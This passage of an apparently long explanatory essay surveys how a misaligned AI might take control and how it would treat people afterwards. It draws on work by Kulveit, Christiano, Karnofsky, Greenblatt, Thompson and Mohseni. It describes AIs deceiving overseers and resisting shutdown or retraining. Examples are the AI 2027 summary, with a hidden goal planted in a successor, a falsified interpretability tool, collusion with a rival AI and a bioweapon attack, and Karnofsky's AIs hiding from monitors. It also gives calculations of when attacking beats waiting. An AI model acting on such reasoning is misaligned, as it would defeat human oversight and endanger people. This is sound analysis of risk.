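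The AI gains control only when its employers can't take the decisions back. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI run its grid and keeps 200 trained operators ready to take over within an hour. Fifteen years later, the operators have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The company can still legally switch the AI off, but doing so would now cause years of blackouts. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills even before AI can fully replace them, because few would spend years training for work they expected to lose.

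The same thing could happen in politics. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AIs become better than humans at discussing policy, assessing risks and avoiding scandals. The AIs begin as advisers to politicians who all but promise voters to do whatever the AI recommends. The economy improves by the usual measures, and some countries later allow AIs to hold office. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible change, in which politicians still make the final decisions but ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

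A law that requires human approval would help only if people had time to consider each decision. An official who had to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. Better protection might come from limiting how long an AI can hold a power before people must renew it, getting second opinions from independently built systems, and regularly running important services without AI. A serious public failure might also make people withdraw an AI's authority while they still could.

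People could hand over authority to an AI whether or not it is misaligned. An AI that shared its users' goals might run a power grid exactly as a misaligned one would, and the difference might appear only when people tried to take back control of the grid.

### An economy that does not need people

AI could also change who holds power by making human work unnecessary. It would start as cheap labour, because companies can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computers that run it, whereas a human accountant takes years to train and can't work day and night. As AIs took on more work, people would see rapid growth, new products and probably lower prices.

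Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies serve human needs largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee because people want it and earn enough to buy it. If AIs did nearly all the work and people received no other income, companies would have less reason to produce what humans want, because their main customers would be machines and the businesses that run them.

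Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and a public that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. This gives ordinary people some power even under a dictator, who must worry that troops might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated troops would remove that worry. Taxes on AI companies could also replace taxes on wages, leaving a government with less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

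People can lose their influence without becoming poorer. Suppose humans earn 100 units a year and AI-run businesses earn 50. If human income stays the same while the businesses' income grows to 10,000, the human share of income falls from two thirds to about 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, machines also outbid people for land and energy, until many humans can't afford necessities. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, humans starve because covering farmland with solar panels has become more profitable than growing food, although nobody set out to kill them.

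Humans own the machines at the start, and if the machines did what their owners wanted, automation would concentrate power in a small group of people. Most of humanity might then be disempowered without any AI being in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but doubt that owners could supervise AI work once it became too fast, large and complicated to follow. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies but rely on AI advisers that manipulate them into thinking their money is having the effect they intended.

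Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving every citizen an income. That would solve poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Strikes and pressure from taxpayers influence governments only while those governments need workers and taxpayers, so rights to income and representation would be easiest to secure before automation was complete.

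The economic route also fails if automation stops partway. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AIs could design chips and draft laws but couldn't repair a power line, human electricians could still halt the economy. The AIs' independence, as described earlier, would still be low, and humans would keep some of their leverage.

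### The "race" ending of AI 2027

An AI could combine these methods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, and in the "race" ending an AI uses all four.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. The signs are inconclusive and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so OpenBrain's oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

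Agent-5 starts work inside the company in November 2027. Of the AIs that monitor it, Agent-4 is on its side and the older ones are too weak to understand it. Agent-5 builds a tool that supposedly reveals what an AI is thinking. The tool gives correct answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. This reassures the committee, which gives Agent-5 more freedom. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. The American president refuses because his country is winning.

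By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. It slants its advice, arranges favours between politicians, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. It could attempt a coup but waits, because people might still manage to switch it off and it cares more about certainty than speed. In 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but politicians who follow its advice treat them so generously that they are happy to be replaced.

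DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying new weapons. Both countries create special zones where AIs direct factory construction, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the AIs that designed it.

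In the *AI 2027* scenario, political leaders keep their offices, and other people live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of working. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower humans, but no one sees any sign that they will. In mid-2030, humans are getting in the way of Consensus-1's expansion, so it spreads biological weapons through major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. According to the scenario, humans probably had their last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, more than two years before the attack.

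The ending shows how the steps could fit together, but a story is not evidence that they are likely. Many of them have to go right for the AI, and the early ones depend on people ignoring warnings. In the other ending, two votes change and the committee decides six to four to slow down, while humans can still investigate the AI and understand what they find. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions the copies separately, catches them telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down.

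### Losing control without a plan

Humans can defeat Agent-4 in the second ending because it has a secret they can discover. In the first scenario in *What failure looks like*, there may be no secret plan. AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, and those goals differ from what people really want. A police force that asked an AI to reduce reported crime might find that discouraging victims from reporting crimes worked better than catching criminals. A company that asked for higher profits might end up manipulating its customers.

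At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the AIs' behavior might not look much worse than ordinary corporate lobbying.

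Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that humans could lose control even if no AI sought power and each one followed its instructions. In that case, perhaps no AI would be in control either. The usual safety measures would offer little protection. For example, testing an AI for deception could expose Agent-4, but it would not reveal a problem with thousands of honest systems that together made human decisions irrelevant.

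Even if none of the AIs wanted to keep power, people who tried to take it back would face resistance from other people. Companies that had profited from replacing workers could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and any country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals. Societies have sometimes overcome powerful industries, though, and they would have a better chance of doing so again if their AIs answered questions honestly than if the AIs tried to mislead them.

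The planned and unplanned versions can also occur together. Christiano's second scenario, which includes AIs that seek influence, starts in the same world as his first. People would have come to depend on AI for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that wanted control could exploit that dependence even though it had done little to create it.

### Whether intelligence is enough

All the planned versions assume that an AI can turn intelligence into power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of AI as a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but were still ordinary technologies. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, explains that they share Ernest Davis's doubt that a more capable AI automatically becomes more powerful. Whether it does depends on the institutions, incentives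 and rules around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages, which a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates with an example. A company invents a new language model, someone turns it into a useful tool for legal research, and law firms gradually adopt it. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also think exam scores are a poor guide to how useful an AI will be in practice. An AI might pass every medical exam in its first week, but it could still be many years before a hospital allowed it to treat patients unsupervised.

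Faster thinking also can't remove every delay in science. If a drug might cause harm five years after patients take it, researchers have to wait five years to find out. Societies are also hard to predict, partly because small events can have large effects. If the error in a political forecast doubled every week, an AI that began with information a thousand times more accurate than its rivals' could forecast only about ten weeks further ahead than they could. Many people would also distrust a powerful AI from the start, however good its arguments were.

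These are serious obstacles, but they don't affect every route equally. Slow adoption could delay a handover of authority by decades without preventing it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily remain like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, reports that Narayanan himself has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. If that account is right, people who doubt that superintelligence is coming may still expect humans to delegate a great deal to AI.

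Distrust might not stop people from becoming dependent on AI either. Many people who dislike banks still need a bank account, and a manager who distrusted AI might use it because every competitor did. An AI the public distrusted could also write speeches for a politician the public liked. Slow institutions would protect people from an AI that needed official permission, but they would help one already in place because they would take longer to notice a problem and pass laws against it.

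An AI could also partly get around the limits on experiments and forecasts. Better reasoning might let it run two experiments where humans would run ten, though it would still have to wait for those two to finish. Many ways of gaining power, such as trading, lobbying and hiring people, require no scientific breakthroughs. An AI that could respond quickly to events would also have less need to predict them, just as a sailor can steer through waves without predicting each one.

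The objection is strongest against a rapid takeover through persuasion, in which an AI would have to win over many suspicious people with conflicting interests before any of them organised against it. It also weakens the case for concealment, because a long delay gives people more chances to discover the truth. It is weakest against the gradual routes, which work through slow adoption. Extra decades would help against those only if people used the time to stay able to manage without AI, for example by continuing to train operators who could run the electricity grid themselves.

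## Why a far superior AI might still use force

An AI that could gain control through advice, contracts and investment would still have to survive until its plan worked. It might prefer force if people were likely to stop it first, if they could still hurt it, if it wanted the resources they occupied, or if waiting would set back its goals.

### What force could offer

A far superior AI might still use force if waiting carried a substantial risk of discovery. Suppose a quiet plan needs 20 years, and each year developers have a 3% chance of discovering it and switching the AI off. The plan then has about a 54% chance of lasting to the end, so an AI with a 70% chance of winning by a sudden attack would do better to attack. Retraining is as much of a threat as shutdown, because the retrained AI would work toward different goals. An AI that hid well enough to cut the risk to 0.1% a year would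 have a 98% chance of lasting 20 years, and little reason to hurry.

People who couldn't outwit an AI might still be able to bomb its data centres or train a competitor. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. A reader replied in the comments that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use very little of such an AI's resources. That is a good answer for an AI with its own factories and power stations, but an AI in its first months would have few guards to spare. It would therefore have the strongest motive to attack when it was least sure of winning.

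Soares thinks that an indifferent AI would kill people even if they posed no threat, because it could use the energy and materials around them for something else. By his unchecked estimate, burning all the living things on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight brings there in a day. The AI could use this energy as well as sunlight, so it would gain from burning them as long as collecting them took less energy than they released. If it also surrounded the sun with machines to capture its light, people would freeze even if it did nothing to them directly. This argument assumes that the AI has a goal that more resources always serve, and that it gives no weight to the people in the way.

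Force can also be quicker. An AI that valued a result 5% less for each year it had to wait would treat certain control in ten years as worth about 60% of control today, so it would prefer an immediate attack with a 65% chance of success. An AI that cared equally about all future years would lose very little by waiting, unless a rival was about to catch up.

### Four forms of violence

In an *open war*, humans know they are fighting an AI. Armies might shell data centres while the AI cuts off electricity to cities. Of the four forms, only this one is always open conflict.

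An AI could use force without starting a war if it made a *sudden strike*. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. A perfect strike like this wouldn't be open conflict, because its victims would never learn that they had an opponent. But if the strike missed a working government and a few armed submarines, it could quickly lead to open conflict.

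*Industrial expansion* could kill people without any attack on them, as in Bostrom's scenario of an Earth covered with power plants and computing facilities. This would become open conflict only if people resisted.

Finally, an AI might deliberately kill people after its control was secure, as it does with a biological attack in *AI 2027*. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI with lasting control would have billions of years to carry out its plans, so it wouldn't need to hurry. Massacring people who can't fight back isn't open conflict either.

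### Force without superintelligence

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, the former charity researcher Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being vastly superhuman. He leaves aside why they would want to, and assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities cooperate against humans.

Karnofsky's argument rests mainly on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that a developer who trained the first human-level AI around 2036 could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve US military personnel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age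 population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Even if each copy needed a hundred times more computing power than he assumes, there would still be several million.

People could switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property and computers, make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work, or offer a government their help in return for protection. They could then build up weapons until humans hesitated to attack them, as states now hesitate to attack many small countries. In the meantime, most of the AIs would behave well, avoiding hopeless local uprisings until they could all rebel together.

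Cooperation among the AIs is the hardest part of this scenario to believe. AIs that belonged to different companies would have to trust one another while hiding from the people and software monitoring them. Any method that let one AI check another's intentions, such as reading its code, might also help the overseers. Karnofsky's AIs would be more likely than a superintelligence to end up in an open war, because they would be worse at keeping secrets and less sure of a quick victory. But hundreds of millions of AIs working tirelessly at expert level might together outperform any human organisation, in which case the group could be a superintelligence even if none of its members was.

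### How dependence on people delays force

AI Impacts describes how an AI that relied on human workers would destroy itself by killing them. Power stations need staff and spare parts, so the electricity supply would fail. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

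Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be harder for an AI to wipe out humanity than many people assume. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND's list of what an AI would need to do this includes a way to survive without human maintainers.

An AI's dependence on people protects only those it needs, and only from force that would interrupt their work. A coup that replaced a government but left engineers in their jobs might not affect the electricity supply. An AI could also threaten workers instead of killing them.

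The protection would weaken as the AI came to depend less on humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. AIs couldn't safely kill everyone before that point, but mass killing could become practical earlier. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with a small group of willing helpers or prisoners. They wouldn't need to be experts, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and instruct them through earpieces.

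Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the delay will last. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He points out that robots still can't match human hands and that they break down too often. Sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years ago, and they still haven't. Even when a robot can do 99% of a job, a person has to be there for the rest, perhaps at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

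Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, not their bodies. If factories now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, doubling output annually would bring that to over 10 million a year after a decade. She also suggests that an AI might skip conventional robots and direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which may matter more for a vastly superhuman AI. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some alternative to human labour, but he thinks it could take decades.

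An AI might be able to use force before it could do everything itself, if it were confident that it could learn to make chips before its existing ones wore out. If it ran a tenth of the world's chips at a time and replaced them every six years from storage, the supply would last 60 years, provided the stored chips didn't decay. It would still need enough robots to keep the power on and make repairs, and a mistake about its own abilities could be fatal.

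AI Impacts argues that a cautious AI would want to test those abilities first, and that an AI running its own chip factory would be easier to notice than one lying about its goals. But such tests might not give much warning, because companies have commercial reasons to automate chip factories and power stations. People might run the tests themselves and regard each success as good news.

### The cost of sparing people

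Even an AI that no longer needed people might have reasons not to attack them. If it were unsure of winning, it might wait for better odds, because a failed attack would reveal its aims. If it already had control, leaving people alive might take very few of its resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three main premises in the book: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost certainly want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that no existing plan would prevent this. The review adds that the book barely argues for some other premises it needs, including that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals.

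They expect most of the deaths to come from the AI's use of the Earth's resources, which wouldn't require hatred or a war. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep them. They also think the AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They don't claim to be certain, and *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also in the supplement, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

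In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano says he thinks the chance that a takeover would kill billions is closer to 50% than to 99%. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The main drawback of sparing people would be slower growth while the AI kept the Earth habitable, which he expects would delay it by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's own resources would be about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals or honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI with even a faint preference for human survival might therefore accept this loss.

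Those fractions are small because they compare people's needs with everything the AI might ever reach, including other galaxies. During the AI's first years on Earth, people would be using a much larger share of the resources available. Farming alone uses about 44% of habitable land. For a patient AI, working around the farms would mean only a short delay. But an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would see a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, roughly four million times as large as a billionth.

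Soares replied that he had been discussing only an AI that didn't care about people at all, not one that cared slightly. If an AI is completely indifferent to people and wants unlimited resources, even a tiny gain is enough reason to kill them. If it cares a little, the outcome depends on whether it cares enough to give up that gain.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He considers only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes those in which they acquire it through deals with humans that they mostly keep, such as honest trade. If such a takeover happens, he expects about 50% of people to die on average and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

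He thinks industrial expansion is the most likely cause. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation they met later, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never get around to acting on it. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for AIs that care more strongly and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

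The takeover itself could also be deadly. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the violence of taking power, including failed attempts, to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people because they would have fewer ways to ensure they win. An AI might also limit the killing to keep its human allies. He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, but he estimates that this possibility adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

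These results depend heavily on the 85% chance that the AI would care even slightly about people. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, and neither estimate comes from measurement. If 15% is right, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%, and expansion would probably kill most people.

Readers also disputed what slight caring would lead an AI to do. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared an AI that mildly valued the Earth to a shopper who likes apples a little and peaches much more, and so buys only peaches. If the AI had to give up a galaxy to save the Earth, it might likewise choose the galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, and that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. An AI with that willingness could spare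 people when doing so required little sacrifice, but the 85% then has to refer to this willingness and not to any faint liking for humans.

The reasons for violence would probably change as an AI grew stronger. A weak AI might kill because it couldn't otherwise win or feel safe, so *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* places most of the extinction risk in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. A vastly superhuman AI would have less need to kill in order to win, but its industry could do far more damage, so its superiority would make people safer only if it also had some reason to protect them.

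### Which form of takeover each assumption favours

How an AI might use force depends on the combination of assumptions in the table. A fast, secretive AI that still needed workers would have reason to seize a government and leave the economy running. If it no longer needed workers, it could consider killing most people in a single strike. Open war would be most likely if people discovered the AI's aims while both sides still thought they could win.

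| Assumption | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed:** the AI becomes far superior within days or weeks. | A sudden strike or coup, before people or rivals can react | A gradual handover of authority and wealth |
| **Independence:** the AI can maintain its computers and power supply without people. | A strike that kills most people, or deaths from industrial expansion | Persuasion, delegated authority, or a coup that leaves workers in their jobs |
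| **Secrecy:** the AI can hide its aims until it is sure of winning. | A quiet takeover, or a strike that leaves no war to fight | Open war, or a bargain if each side can trust the other to keep it |
| **Appetite for resources:** the AI's goals always benefit from more land, energy and materials. | Deaths from industrial expansion once the AI has control, unless it cares enough to spare people | Control that leaves people alive but powerless, or no takeover at all |

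## How humans would fare under an AI that rules unopposed

Suppose an AI has gained control without a war, nobody can overthrow it, and it doesn't need to kill anyone to be secure. If people can still make things it wants, it has a selfish reason to keep them productive. Once they can't, their welfare depends on whether the AI cares about them or happens to want nothing they have.

### Taxes instead of plunder

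The economist Mancur Olson used the example of a bandit who settles in a village to explain why some dictators hold back. A bandit passing through has reason to take everything he can carry, but one who stays can do better by taking a share of each harvest and leaving the villagers enough to plant the next one. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) extends this idea to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, always wants more resources and is too strong for anyone to punish. In this version of the model, people also have no rival AI to flee to.

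Each year the AI can buy from people, tax them or plunder them. It never buys, because taxing gets it goods for nothing. Plunder yields a large amount S in the first year but only a small amount s in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce much less. Taxes yield T every year, which is less than S but more than s. The AI does better by taxing if it is patient enough, meaning that its discount factor is at least (S − T)/(S − s).

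For example, suppose plunder yields 100 units in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, while taxes yield 30 a year. The threshold discount factor is then 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would value taxes at 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 units and plunder at 100 + 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 145 units, so it would tax. With a factor of 0.5, the values would be 60 and 105, so it would plunder.

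Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. It could restore itself from backups, so it would have no natural lifespan and most of its existence would lie in the future. He therefore warns against proposals to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals. Such an AI might have less reason to seek power, but if it became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to plunder. He may be too confident about patience, though, because an AI with a long life wouldn't necessarily value its future. If its goal had a deadline next year, it might not care what people produced afterwards.

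The formula also puts no limit on the tax. If the AI could collect 60 units a year without discouraging people from working, the threshold would fall to 40/95, or about 0.42. Even a fairly impatient AI would then choose taxes over plunder, but people would keep much less of what they made. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. A patient owner would give enslaved people food, education and healthcare as long as this increased what the owner could extract from them.

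He adds that the AI might limit itself, perhaps by fixing its tax rates in advance, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they produce. Human rulers have done this, but they usually faced parliaments, creditors or rivals who could punish them for breaking their word. An unopposed AI would have to persuade people that it would keep a promise nobody could enforce.

### When the AI could use the resources better

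All of this assumes that human output stays valuable. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than any person, its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft, in which case it would gain by leaving the mining to people.

Comparative advantage shows that people could still do something useful, but not that their work would be worth what it takes to support them. A miner needs food, and the AI might earn more by covering the farmland with solar panels. To include that option, we can add s, the amount the AI makes each year from the resources it has seized. With S at 100 and T at 30 as before, the threshold rises quickly as s grows.

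| What the AI earns each year after plunder | Discount factor at which taxing becomes better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None below 1 |

Once the AI can earn more from the resources than from taxing the people who use them, its patience no longer protects those people and instead gives it a stronger reason to take everything. Suppose it would earn 40 units a year after plundering. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 then gains 80 units by plundering instead of taxing, while a more patient AI, with a factor of 0.9, gains 160.

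Thompson thinks an AI that didn't rely on human inputs at all would have little reason to steal. He thinks its industry might harm people as a side effect, though, and that people might pay it to pollute less. It's hard to see what they could pay with. The AI would not accept their money if it had no use for anything people own or make, and if it wanted their land, it could take it.

### Payment in advance

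Thompson considers a still worse situation, in which the AI has no lasting stake in people and gets only one chance to take from them. If people have built up a surplus, the AI will seize it. But it can't seize goods that don't exist yet, so people can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. An AI that wants more has to pay first and wait for delivery. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how producers dealt with bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

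The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the waiting time is at least I/E, where E is what it gains from buying the goods and I is what it gains from ignoring people and doing something else. If E is 50 units and I is 40, the threshold is 0.8. If the AI finds an alternative worth 49 units, the threshold rises to 0.98. If its discount factor is below the threshold, the AI ignores people, who stay poor but keep what little they have.

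This case depends on people being able to withhold their work. Billions of them would have to do so together, and the AI in the model has no way to force them to produce. But an AI that controlled the food supply could demand work without paying for it first. The case again assumes that the AI doesn't want the land people live on, since otherwise it would have no reason to leave them alone.

### Trading with ants

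Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* that humans would trade with ants if they could talk to them. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes or keeping other insects out of a kitchen, and they would presumably do it for sugar, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. An AI could do both with people, so the lack of trade with ants, which skeptics often cite, is a poor reason to doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans.

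Grace is right that language makes deals possible, but whether a deal is worth making also depends on the alternatives. If a cheap machine could clean the pipe, nobody would hire ants to do it, however well they could talk. And if a builder wanted the ground under their nest, the ants could keep it only by offering work worth more to the builder than the land.

Horses are a better comparison than ants in one respect, because people could direct horses well enough to depend on them for thousands of years. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Similarly, mitochondria have survived for a very long time inside far larger cells that need them, but one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the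 mitochondrion's job.

### Peaceful deals that leave people worse off

Mohseni tests the hope that humans and AI will keep benefiting from each other because each needs the other. He asks whether people are at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a more demanding standard than whether they prefer a deal to a fight.

In one model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. AI makes resources m times as productive in human hands, so people who hold a share x get a payoff of 1 − e^(−mx). Before AI, they held everything and m was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. With AI, a share of 1/m gives them the same payoff. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they are as well off with a tenth of the resources as they were with all of them.

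An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to maintain its own output. If its independence is 0.7, it would lose 30% of its output without people, so it would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep them working. People need 10%, so a deal could give them more than they need. With an independence of 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5%, and no deal it accepted could restore people to their old level. Trade alone can do that only while independence is below 0.9, which is one minus the share people need. If keeping human workers and institutions running took a fifth of all resources instead of a tenth, the limit would be 0.8.

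Even below the limit, people may not get a good deal. Suppose the AI needs human workers, supporting them takes 5% of the resources, and people would lose half their old welfare if talks broke down. An AI strong enough to dictate terms would offer people 5%. They would accept, because their payoff would be about 0.39, compared with 0.32 if they refused. This would avoid fighting and waste, but people's payoff before AI was 0.63, so they would be more than a third worse off than if the AI had never existed.

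Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In about 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to such a division in only about 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities.

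People could also get a better deal if they could hurt the AI. To secure a tenth of the resources from a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output if talks failed. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, they could destroy only about a hundredth of its output.

The economics writer Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited. Mohseni points out that Smith allows an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy they consume to run more AI.

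### Rights to own property and make contracts

Some writers think law could protect people by giving AIs something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Switching an AI off or retraining it counts as a human attack.

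| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores humans** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back is worth 1,000 instead of nothing, and if it doesn't, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down can't be threatened with anything worse.

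Salib and Goldstein show that giving the AI a right not to be switched off could work with these payoffs. If the right gave an AI that obeyed humans 1,500 and left the humans 3,500, the AI would do better to obey than to attack, and humans would do better to exploit it than to leave it alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If the gain from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

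Humans and an AI could both gain from contracts. People might trade computing time to an AI for a cancer treatment, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue. But Salib and Goldstein argue that many small trades would make peace worth more than victory.

Suppose that trade would earn each side 150 a year on top of the payoffs in the table, and that each has a discount factor of 0.95. The trade is then worth 3,000 to each, which raises the value of peace to 6,000, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If the AI's gain from trade fell to 50 a year, peace would be worth only 4,000 to it, and attacking would again be worth more.

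The case for contracts, like Goldstein's argument about war, covers only AIs of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They add that comparative advantage could still keep people useful to some superintelligent AIs for a long time. But an AI that ruled unopposed would also control whoever enforced its contracts. As Mohseni argues, if another AI enforced them, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

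Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a related case for legal rights. He argues that AIs controlled by their owners have to hide any goals their owners dislike, whereas AIs that could legally earn money and spend it on those goals would have less reason to hide them. One commenter answered that an AI will look for ways around the law whatever the law permits. An AI that wants paperclips can make more if it may own property, and might make even more if it could also secretly start a pandemic. Barnett replied that for AIs of roughly human ability, the risk of getting caught would make crime a poor strategy. That reply is reasonable for an AI that can be caught, but it doesn't apply to one that nobody can punish.

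### Too weak to be worth harming

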